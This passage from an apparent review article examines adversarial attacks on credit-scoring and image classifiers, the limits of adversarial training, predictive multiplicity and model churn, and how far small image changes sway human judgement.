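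The forest appears sturdier than most of the networks partly because the attack on it was weak. A tree's output stays constant until a field crosses one of its thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first stage of the attack can't run. Djilani and colleagues also tried the altered applications made for each model on the others. Those made for VIME cut the forest's refusals to 6.5%, far below the 27.5% from the attack on the forest itself. They cut XGBoost's to 10.2%, about the same as a direct attack. Tree models therefore give little protection here.

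These tests are severe because an attack could move a single field across half its range. The budget was 0.5 on the rescaled fields, and TabularBench measures distance by Euclidean length. For the two foundation models, doubling the budget to 1.0 made almost no further difference on the loan data, which suggests that something other than distance, such as the rules, kept the remaining applications from being flipped.

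The attacker's knowledge of the target's context mattered more. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a copy of TabPFN v2 that had the same context as the target, the target refused only 9.2% of the altered applications. It refused 32.6% when the copy had different loans from the same source, and 46.0% when the copy had only a tenth of the target's context.

The models are also weak predictors. Both foundation models have an AUC of about 0.71 on this task. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model that barely separates good applicants from bad ones tends to give many of them similar scores near the cut-off, where a modest change is enough to flip the decision.

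### Do the defences work on loan data?

Adversarial training worked very well for two of the networks in the table. Training on altered applications raised the share of attacked applications that TabTransformer refused from 5.6% to 69.9%, and RLN improved almost as much. The method failed for the others. VIME gained little, and STG lost most of the resistance it already had. TabNet afterward refused none of the applicants it should have refused, attacked or not. A model that approves everyone never changes its answer, so it has perfect local stability but is useless to a lender.

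TabNet's result is a reason to read the successes carefully too, because the scores cover only applicants who should be refused. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing more people of every kind. TabTransformer's score on unaltered applications rose from 70.2% to 74.5%, but that alone doesn't show whether the model got better at judging applicants or just became stricter with everyone.

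For the foundation models, Djilani and colleagues tried changing the context as well as the weights. They replaced past loans in the context with altered versions that kept the correct outcomes. This raised TabPFN v2's score under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%, while ordinary adversarial training of its weights raised it only to 12.0%. Its overall accuracy on unaltered loans hardly changed (68.1% before and 67.5% after), so greater strictness can't be the main explanation.

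The choice of training attack made a large difference. When the researchers altered the context with the gradient stage alone, TabPFN v2 refused 42.0% of applications attacked in the same way but only 14.7% of those given the full attack. A bank that tested its defence with gradients alone would have badly overestimated it. TabularBench shows a similar problem with tests that ignore the rules. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to unrestricted attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obeyed the rules, so a bank that relied on the unrestricted test could choose the wrong model.

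### A peer-to-peer lending study

That comparison leaves out logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a simple neural network and a transformer (a network that learns which fields to read together), using 396,030 Lending Club loans, about one in five of which had defaulted.

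Their gradient attacks could change only four fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance owed on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of available credit in use. The one-step gradient sign method and PGD could move each of these by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepFool had no fixed limit. They used all three to try to make defaulters look like repayers. As a fourth test, they added salt-and-pepper noise, which set some values to their highest or lowest level and swapped some loan purposes and zip codes, without targeting a particular prediction.

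Locking the other fields made the attack much less effective. In preliminary runs where PGD could change every field, a budget of 0.1 cut the AUC to 0.74. When it could change only the four open fields, the AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87.

Recall, the percentage of actual defaulters that the model identifies, is more useful to a lender. The last column comes from a second set of averages in the paper's appendix.

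| Undefended model | Unaltered | PGD | DeepFool | DeepFool, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| Simple network | 77.3 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| Transformer | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 60.2 |

In the main results, DeepFool cut the transformer's recall of defaulters from 0.759 to 0.505, while the simple network's fell only from 0.773 to 0.751. The attack made the transformer miss about 3,100 more defaulters in a test set of roughly 62,600 loans. The effect of the attack seems to depend heavily on the choice of network.

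The appendix undermines that reading. Niewzwaag and colleagues say it confirms that the results are stable. The two figures agree for logistic regression, but the gap for the networks under DeepFool shrinks from about 25 points to about 4. They also repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, and the simple network was the most fragile of the three models. DeepFool cut its AUC from 0.698 to 0.545, close to guessing, while logistic regression and the transformer both stayed near 0.64. The study is good evidence that attacks on four fields can damage a model's performance, but it doesn't establish which kind of model resists them best.

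The one-step attack did almost exactly as much damage as the 40-step PGD attack. This must be true for logistic regression because its score is linear. For the two networks, it suggests the score was close to linear in these four fields over the allowed distance.

Some of these lies would be large. The paper gives the budget as a share of each field's range after removing implausible values, not in dollars. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, a budget of 0.1 would let an applicant add $25,000, about a third of the average income in the data. The attacks could also change income and the debt ratio separately, although the debt ratio depends on income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and don't fully capture what a real borrower could do.

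### Did the defended models learn to resist?

Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered applications. The retrained models scored well on AUC. For example, a transformer trained on the one-step attack scored 0.980 when tested on that attack, compared with 0.868 for the undefended version.

But 0.980 is also far above the 0.901 that the same defended model scored on unaltered applications. It caught 68.4% of defaulters who told the truth and 94.4% of those who lied. This can't be genuine robustness, because an attacker can always leave the application unaltered and be caught less often.

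The likely explanation is that the attacks altered only defaulters' applications, in both training and testing. Recall of non-defaulters was exactly the same with and without the gradient attacks (84.0% for the undefended transformer), which means that the attacks did not change non-defaulters' applications. The model could therefore learn to treat signs of alteration, such as an unusual combination of income and debt, as evidence of default. Niewzwaag and colleagues accept that this is part of what happened. In practice, honest applicants with unusual finances might show the same signs, and good borrowers sometimes exaggerate on their applications too.

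Logistic regression allows a more exact check. When an attacker follows the gradient of a linear score, every defaulter's score moves towards approval, so the model can't catch more of them than before. Yet the logistic regression trained on the one-step attack caught 71.0% of unaltered defaulters and 86.8% of altered ones, so the altered applications must have come from an attack on another model, most likely the undefended one. The defended models seem never to have faced an attack aimed at them, and experience with image defences suggests that they would do worse if they did.

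The researchers think training with DeepFool hardens a model more genuinely, because DeepFool makes the smallest change it can and leaves less of a pattern to recognise. Consistent with this, the transformer trained this way caught 72.2% of defaulters whose data was unaltered and 70.7% of those whose data DeepFool had altered. It is still unknown how well the model would resist an attack designed specifically for it.

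They recommend training on a mixture of attacks, since a lender can't know which one it will face. Training on only gradient attacks or only salt-and-pepper noise gave no real protection against the other. Training on the mixture gave the transformer some protection against every attack and left its accuracy on unaltered loans about the same, at 82.5%. But this model too caught far more defaulters after the one-step attack (95.4%) than before it (75.0%), so the same doubt applies.

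The claim that defence did not reduce ordinary accuracy also needs qualifying. The transformer trained on the one-step attack classified 84.6% of unaltered loans correctly, up from 82.4%, by labelling fewer people as likely defaulters. Its recall of defaulters fell by more than seven points. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer might not consider this an improvement.

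### Is the prediction too good?

All three models had an AUC of about 0.905 on unaltered loans. That is surprisingly high for Lending Club data, since Djilani and colleagues report 0.71 for the foundation models. On the Prosper loans, the same three models reached only about 0.70.

One possible reason is leakage, in which a model receives information the lender wouldn't have when deciding. Lending Club's raw records include fields such as the month of the last payment, which could largely reveal the outcome. But Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the issue date as a precaution, and the inputs they name don't include any payments made after the loan. So there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

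Zip codes could also explain the high score. The models received a separate yes-or-no column for each code, so if defaults in this extract are concentrated in a few codes, the models could predict much of the outcome from the zip code alone. Retraining the models without zip codes would be a simple test, but until someone does that, the cause of the score is unknown.

The answer also affects how to interpret the attack results, because the gradient attacks couldn't alter the zip code. If the zip code revealed who defaulted, the model would keep refusing those people whatever income they claimed. Some of the models' apparent stability on Lending Club data could therefore come from a field that would be much less informative for a real lender. The Prosper results are consistent with this, since the fixed fields predicted less there and the same attacks did much more harm to the simple network.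 But Prosper's data set is also much smaller, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### Models that can move only one way

Lenders often know whether raising a field should raise or lower the estimated risk, so they can build that direction into the model, an option that developers of image classifiers lack. A model is monotonic in a field if raising that field can only move the estimated risk one way. A bank might require that a higher debt ratio never lowers the estimated risk and a higher income never raises it. Logistic regression is automatically monotonic in each of its inputs, though the bank should check that its coefficients have sensible signs. Developers can impose the same condition on tree ensembles and on suitably designed networks.

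This prevents an applicant from losing a loan by having less debt when everything else is equal. It also means an attacker gains nothing from combinations in which some debts go up and others go down, which an unrestricted network might score favorably.

Monotonicity also makes testing easier, because the tester can work out the worst case directly instead of searching for it. If a credit model is monotonic in every numeric field that can be changed, the worst case is the application with each of those fields at its most favourable allowed value. The tester scores that one application, and if the model still refuses it, no smaller change within the limits can succeed. The tester has to check each allowed option separately for category fields. If the relation rules forbid the most favourable combination, the test overstates the risk, which is the safer error.

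Suppose the bank thinks applicants could understate their debt ratio by up to 5 points without being caught. In the earlier example, a 5-point lie would lower Carla's estimated risk from 35% to about 31%, so no lie within that range would get her approved. Ben's risk would fall from 21% to about 18%, which would get him approved, so the bank knows to check his file.

Monotonicity doesn't limit how sharply the estimated risk can change, however. A rule that approves everyone with a debt ratio below 20% and refuses everyone else is monotonic, but it gives opposite answers at 19.9% and 20.1%. Monotonicity also makes it easier for applicants to work out whether to overstate or understate a figure. It can reduce accuracy where the true relationship changes direction. For instance, people who use none of their available credit may be riskier than people who use a little, if lenders know less about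 how they repay.

The size of the benefit on real loans is uncertain. Niewzwaag and colleagues mention monotonicity only as something that future attacks should respect, and did not test it as a defence. They do recommend that lenders check influential fields against outside sources. This works with any model, because the applicant can't misstate a verified field. If the bank gets Ben's debts from a credit bureau and his income from his employer, he can't leave out the $66 payment. He could still pay off the debt, but that would be an honest change to his finances and might justify a different decision.

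## How often do decisions flip when nobody is attacking?

Robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands an attack that searches for the most damaging change, so a score of 0% is a poor guide to how often a noisy camera or a typing mistake would flip the model's answer. The gap between the effects of attacks and ordinary variation depends heavily on how many inputs the model has.

### Why random changes mostly cancel

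Take a linear score with n inputs whose weights all have the same size, a, though some are positive and some negative. An attacker who can move each input by ε makes all the changes push the same way, which shifts the score by nεa. Now suppose that each input moves up or down by ε on the toss of a coin. The average shift is zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation of the sum. The variances of independent changes add up to n(εa)², so

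typical random shift = √n · εa

worst-case shift ÷ typical random shift = √n

For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the worst-case shift in the score is about 388 times the typical random shift. For a credit model with 20 fields, it is about 4.5 times. In the earlier image example, the worst one-level changes shifted the score by 0.59, while random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.0015.

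If an input's distance from the cut-off is a quarter of the worst-case shift, an attacker can flip the decision easily. For the image, that distance is 97 standard deviations of the random shift, so random changes will practically never flip the decision. For the applicant with 20 fields, it is 1.1 standard deviations, and random changes flip the decision about 13% of the time. An image classifier can therefore be both extremely easy to attack and almost immune to random changes, to a degree that a credit model with a roughly linear score can't match.

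The ratio is smaller if a few inputs have most of the weight. If one of the 20 fields has ten times the weight of each other field, the worst-case shift is only about 2.7 times the typical random shift. Many tests draw each change uniformly between −ε and ε, which makes the random changes smaller on average and raises all these ratios by a factor of √3.

The calculation also assumes that the score is linear over the whole distance and that the changes are independent. A tree model's score moves in jumps, and in a deep network heavy noise can push most pictures towards the same wrong label instead of cancelling out. The changes are not independent when one cause alters many inputs together, such as when a cloud darkens a whole scene or a credit bureau merges the records of two people with the same name.

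### Noise on images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 229 trained image classifiers by what they call probabilistic robustness:

probabilistic robustness of x = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ within the budget

They estimated it by making 100 copies of each test picture with random noise added, then averaging over the pictures the network had labelled correctly without noise. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. The last two columns give the percentage of noisy copies that kept the correct label, for noise spread evenly up to the stated size.

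| Training | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack, 8/255 | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| On random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

The attack flipped all of the ordinary network's correct answers, while random noise within the same limit flipped about one in 42. A much larger network, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, had 0.0% accuracy under attack but kept 99.3% of its correct labels under noise. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits in 2013, and it has persisted in newer, more accurate networks.

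The flips are concentrated in a small group of pictures. For the ordinary ResNet-18, about 90% of the pictures kept their label in at least 99 of every 100 noisy copies, but 5% lost it in more than 10 of every 100. Those 5% presumably lie close to a decision boundary, much as Ben's application lies close to the bank's cut-off.

With heavier noise, at a setting of 0.12, a pixel value can move by about 31 of its 256 levels, and the ordinary network loses more than half of its correct labels. The loss also depends on the noise's distribution. Gaussian noise at the same setting leaves only 30.6% of the labels intact.

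Training on random noise made the network steadier against noise with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it didn't help against AutoAttack. A developer can therefore remove most of the natural flips without removing the adversarial ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that removing the adversarial flips also removes natural ones, since adversarial training gives the best results against noise too, in their words "for free".

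That phrase leaves out the loss of clean accuracy, which the paper itself reports. The noise columns count only pictures that the network first got right, and the adversarially trained network started with fewer of them. Multiplying each figure in those columns by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures it labels correctly both before and after the noise. Under faint noise, up to 8/255, the ordinary network does better, with 92.6% against 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. Under heavy noise, up to 0.12, the ordinary network falls to 44.6%, while the adversarially trained one still gets 79.5%.

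Good results against noise are weak evidence of how a model handles other ordinary variation. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, as it might between two frames of a video, values along sharp edges change by far more than 8/255, and neighbouring values change together. Blur and fog also change many pixels together. The effects of such changes need not cancel out, so flip rates for them have to be measured separately.

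### Random changes to tables of data

Tables have far fewer inputs than pictures, so random changes should do relatively more harm. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* by comparing how XGBoost and the tabular foundation models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classified records of network traffic as harmless or malicious.

They attacked each model through a substitute, a small neural network that imitated its outputs. They measured the attack's budget in standard deviations, so ε = 0.50 allows every field to move by up to half a standard deviation. As a control, they changed every field by a random amount drawn from the same range. Both tests used only rows that the model had classified correctly.

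N-BaIoT records traffic from household devices and has 114 usable fields. On this data set, the attack at ε = 0.50 flipped 64.7% of XGBoost's answers and the random changes flipped 26.1%, even though all the models were more than 99% accurate on unaltered rows. If the score were linear and weighted all 114 fields equally, the attack would shift it about 18 times as far as a typical random change. The high random flip rate suggests that XGBoost relied on a few fields or that many rows lay close to one of its thresholds.

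At smaller budgets, the direction of the change mattered more. The gap between XGBoost's flip rates under the attack and under random changes was widest at ε = 0.10, where it reached 52 percentage points. TabICL behaved differently on the other data set, CIC-IDS2017, where the attack's advantage over random changes fell from 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 to 0.6 points at ε = 0.50 because random changes became almost as damaging as the attack.

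A linear score with two categories could not produce that result. Random changes would push a row away from the boundary as often as towards it, so they would flip any given row at most half the time, whereas a perfect attack would flip every row that a change of that size can flip. Either TabICL's score is far from linear over that distance, or the attack missed better directions. It may have missed them because it used an imitation of the model. Nassiri and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the result as general sensitivity to perturbation.

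The 26.1% is not an estimate for loan applicants. Nassiri and colleagues let every field change and did not require the fields to agree with one another, whereas an applicant who makes a mistake usually gets only one or two fields wrong. They also accept that their largest budget may be unrealistic even for some traffic data. When they ran unaltered rows twice, all three models gave each row the same answer both times, so the models were repeatable in these tests whatever their local stability.

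### Errors in credit files

If a bank checks debts with a credit bureau, Ben can't hide his $66 monthly payment. But if the bureau still lists a loan he has already paid off, the same check can add a payment he doesn't owe. Ben is so close to the bank's limit that the bank would deny his application because of this one wrong entry.

How often this happens depends on how many files contain an error, how far the error moves the score and how crowded the applicants are around the cut-off. For errors that are small compared with the spread of the scores,

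share of all decisions flipped ≈ share of files with an error × average shift × share of applicants per point of score near the cut-off

Suppose an error moves the estimated risk by 1.5 percentage points on average, and 2% of applicants fall within each point of risk near the cut-off. An error that raises the risk by 1.5 points changes the decision only for applicants less than 1.5 points below the cut-off, who make up 3% of the total. If one file in ten has such an error, the bank makes the wrong decision under its own rule for 0.3% of all applicants. The same error would change many more decisions at a lender whose applicants are mostly close to the cut-off.

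These inputs are invented, and real values are hard to find for the last step, from a wrong entry to a changed decision. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) studies a related quantity, the precision of credit scores for different groups of mortgage applicants, by checking how well the scores predict default over the next 24 months. That can't be converted into a flip rate, because a score may predict badly if the file is wrong, if the file is short, or if the borrower later loses a job.

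A lender could measure directly how often decisions flip by taking files in which the credit bureau corrected an entry and scoring each one before and after the correction. The sample would be somewhat skewed toward people who have just been refused, since they have more reason to check their files. When the two decisions differ, the correction also helps show which one was wrong, which a test with random changes can't do.

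### The same table in a different order

A model's decision can flip even when no fact about the case changes. The order of the columns in a loan table carries no information about the applicant, yet it can affect a tabular foundation model's answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that reordering the columns changed accuracy on a data set by up to 8 percentage points. A change of 8 points means that at least 8% of the answers changed, and possibly more, because some may have become right while others became wrong.

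The cause is how the models mark each column's position. Mitra, a model that doesn't mark positions, gave at least 99.5% of rows the same label after reordering and was about as accurate as competing models. Biloš and colleagues removed the position markers from two other models, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, without retraining them. Both models then gave exactly the same answers under certain kinds of reordering, and their accuracy barely changed.

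A bank can avoid the problem by always using the same order. But the choice of order would still decide some applications, and another bank with the same model and the same past loans could choose a different order.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Choosing a model is arbitrary in the same way, on a larger scale. A number called the seed determines a neural network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Changing only the seed can produce equally accurate models that disagree about some people, which is called predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical models, concludes that relying on any single model exposes some patients to a prediction that depends on the seed.

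Researchers call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a loan applicant rejected by one model may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

One measure of the disagreement is ambiguity, the share of people who get different answers from at least two models in the set. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that calculating this share exactly is generally intractable, so researchers either approximate it or consider only certain kinds of model. Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, like robust accuracy. If 100 of 101 models approve Ana and one refuses her, she counts fully toward the share, although a bank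 that picked one of the models at random would have only about a 1% chance of refusing her.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the probability instead. They define self-consistency as the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B models produce B₀ refusals and B₁ approvals for that person,

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / ( B·(B − 1) )

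If 82 of 101 models approve Ana and 19 refuse her, her self-consistency is about 0.69. The value is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

### How many people would get another answer?

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a widely studied set of records used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. They drew a fresh sample from the same training records for each forest. For about half of the people in the test set, two forests picked at random had less than a 70% chance of agreeing. For nearly a quarter, the chance was close to 50%, so the choice of sample made their prediction almost a coin toss. These figures imply that two forests would disagree on at least about a fifth of the people. By comparison, the rounding differences between chips that Zhang and Chu measured flipped about one mortgage decision in 5,000.

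The experiment changes the training data more than most real updates do. Sampling with replacement normally leaves out about 37% of the records each time, while a bank that retrains on another year of loans usually keeps most of the old ones. Results also vary widely between data sets. On Old Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, though the men's predictions were less stable than the women's.

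*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a newer study of the same kind of prediction, concludes that even when many equally good models exist, their disagreement "may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests". The number of models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. The study recommends estimating average self-consistency and comparing it with the theoretical worst case. A lender could then add requirements such as monotonicity and see how much disagreement remains.

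Clear figures are scarcer for loan applicants than for offenders, but there is reason to expect a good deal of disagreement between models in lending. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* points out that models can differ about a person only if at least one of them is wrong. Credit models make many errors. TabPFN v2, for example, classified about 68% of unaltered Lending Club loans correctly. With only two possible answers, models also agree when both are wrong, so two models with that accuracy could disagree on anywhere from none of the applicants to 64% of them, depending on how often they make mistakes on the same people.

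### When a lender updates its model

Accuracy gives equally little information about what an update will do. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define churn as the flip rate between an old model and a new one:

churn = (1/n) Σ 1( f_old(xᵢ) ≠ f_new(xᵢ) )

In their example, the old model is right on 90% of cases and the new one on 91%. If the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes some of the old model's errors, only 1% of answers change. If the two models never make a mistake on the same case, every error by either model is a changed answer, for a total of 19%. A bank that announced only the one-point improvement could therefore have changed its decision for anywhere from 1% to 19% of applicants.

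Some of those changes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Adam and Haibe-Kains (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, propose keeping the old model and combining its output with the new model's. They report less churn than with earlier methods on image, text and tabular data, with less computation than a full ensemble. But a lender updates its model partly to change decisions, and any such method could preserve the old model's mistakes, such as underestimating the risk of a certain kind of loan.

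Lenders can get some warning of which decisions will change when they update a model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which equally good models disagreed often included most of those whose predictions changed when the training data changed. A lender needs few extra models to look for such cases. On eight sets of chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained one additional model on a resampled training set and ranked the predictions by how much the two models disagreed. This ranking identified the predictions that would flip on retraining better than a single model's own uncertainty did. The method may not work as well on loans, but a bank could easily test it.

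### What a lender can do about unstable cases

Combining several models reduces the influence of any one seed or sample. If 82% of possible models would approve Ana, a majority vote of 11 independently trained models approves her more than 99% of the time. If the possible models split evenly on her, the vote is still equally likely to approve or reject her. Voting therefore makes decisions more consistent for most people on whom models moderately disagree, but doesn't help those whose decisions were most arbitrary.

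A lender can instead refuse to automate those cases. Cooper and colleagues let their ensemble abstain when its members disagree too much. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a legal and technical analysis of the EU's AI law, recommends that providers evaluate and report how strongly competing models conflict on individual cases. Overall accuracy would not show which people those conflicts affect.

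*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes a score that depends on how clearly an ensemble of models favours one answer and how much each model's output varies when its internal representation of the case is slightly perturbed. A case with a low score goes to a human expert. Combining the two measures makes sense because models may disagree about an applicant close to the cut-off, and a small perturbation may also change an individual model's decision.

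In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments with language models, some of them trained on tables of data, ensembles let substantially fewer wrong answers through unchecked than a single model did, and sent moderately more cases to the expert. If all the models make the same error, it can still get through. The method's benefit also depends on how accurate the expert is, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert labels every case correctly.

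## Do small changes flip human decisions too?

Sending a model's unstable cases to a person makes sense only if small changes affect people less. Everyday experience suggests they do with pictures. Nobody mistakes a bus for an ostrich because its pixels have shifted by a level or two. But the attacks that fool networks use the network's own gradients, and nobody can calculate the gradients of a person's brain. Experimenters therefore use networks to make altered images and show them to people. This is a transfer attack, and people are very different from the networks used to make the images.

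### A glimpse of an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took three steps to help the attack transfer from networks to people. They altered each photograph to fool ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another decision-maker. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre of the picture, as the eye does, to reduce one difference between the networks and human vision. Finally, they let each pixel value change by up to 32 of its 255 levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet photographs.

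Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Heavy noise can cause mistakes just by spoiling a picture, so some pictures carried the same alteration upside down as a control. Two networks that had played no part in making the images changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these controls. Most people did worse on the real attack than on either comparison:

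| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the manipulated images than on the controls. Its experiment has the same number of people in every group as the earlier one, so it is probably the same data and not a replication.

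In another condition, neither available label was right. For example, people might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target label more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that these networks lack, and given time, those connections may correct a first impression. Or people may have weaknesses of their own that an attack made with networks doesn't exploit.

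### Longer looks

In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues ran two experiments, each asking 300 people to read altered handwritten digits with no time limit. Altering the digits with the one-step gradient sign method cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.7%. An attack that changes only selected pixels cut it from 96.8% to 94.2%.

The 15-point fall is large, but Harding and colleagues used the most heavily altered images they had. The gradient sign images differed from the originals by an average of 0.38 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment had no upside-down control, so many of the errors may come from digits that were hard to read.

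Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and a more sensitive test. In their most convincing experiment, people saw two copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted. One copy might be an omelette altered towards "cat" and the other the same omelette altered towards "truck". People chose which copy looked more like a cat in some trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Someone who preferred the cleaner copy would choose it in both cases, so only sensitivity to the direction of the change could lead people to consistently choose the copy altered towards the category they were asked about.

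At 2 levels, people chose the copy that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. If the alteration decides a share q of the trials and the rest are random guesses, the score is q + (1 − q)/2. Under that assumption, the alteration decided about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

The effect in people is statistically reliable, with 389 participants in this experiment and similar results in two others. But it is only a slight tendency to choose one of two nearly identical pictures over the other, and people rarely misclassified the altered pictures when they saw them one at a time, even at 16 levels. A tendency this slight would matter mainly for a picture that was already ambiguous, much as a $66 payment matters only to an applicant near the cut-off.

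### Changes that do flip people

Ordinary networks may just be poor guides to what would fool a person. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks instead. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it.

The largest change they allowed in their main experiments had a Euclidean length of 30. That is about five times the maximum under the usual ImageNet budget, though two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of that length, spread evenly across the image, would shift each pixel value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, less than the limit in the 2018 experiment.

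With changes limited to this size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong animal, people chose that one 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had almost none either. The result held for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

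So some changes that are small by this measure do disrupt people's decisions. Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a robust network that had the same design as the one that made the images but was trained separately. Disrupting people as much as the network took a change about twice as large. People were therefore steadier than the network, but by a much smaller margin than earlier experiments implied. The true margin may be smaller still, because a better model of human vision might find smaller changes that disrupt people just as much.

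A robust network tends to change a picture in ways that people can recognise, so the original label may no longer fit, as with some of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The 2018 experiment included a check for this, and unhurried viewers still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues showed every picture for less than a second, so their result can't show whether viewers were fooled or the label no longer fit. The same doubt applies to some of the robust network's own flips, so comparing people with the network is more informative than the 90% alone.

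### Can people guess the network's answer?

Researchers use the term "fooling images" for images that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the network's labels. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification are more closely related than such images suggest.

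Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to that 88%, which is the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough. By the same count, about 45% of people guessing at random would "agree" with the network. The average person matched it on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and nobody matched it on more than half.

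Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments in which some of the alternative labels also fit the image. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain an orange curve. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time with competing labels like these and 49.8% of the time with random alternatives, where chance was 25%. For a set of images resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection by asking people to choose between the network's top label and its second choice, and people still tended to choose the top label. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network gave its top label over 99% confidence, so its second choice need not be a plausible alternative to a person.

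The reanalysis is more convincing about how much people and networks agree. People still see some of what the network responds to, because 10% is well above 2%. But a person who can guess why a network labeled an image "volcano" has not been fooled into seeing a volcano. This dispute is therefore relevant to whether networks resemble human vision, but has very little bearing on whether human decisions are stable.

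### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two deciders with high accuracy will agree on most cases even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this. If the deciders are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

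The measure of shared errors compares this with the overlap that actually occurs:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

On pictures reduced to black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%, so by chance a person and a network would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the pictures. If the actual overlap were 64%, κ would be 0.25. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures.

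Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard networks from 2020 or earlier. The networks shared errors with one another even more than people did. Between people and networks, κ was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Adversarial training might have brought later networks closer to people.

### Pictures built to divide the models

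Reznik and colleagues tested that possibility in 2026 with four robust ImageNet networks. They built what they call controversial images, on which two networks confidently disagree. An image generator turned a list of numbers into a picture, and a search adjusted the numbers to minimise

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

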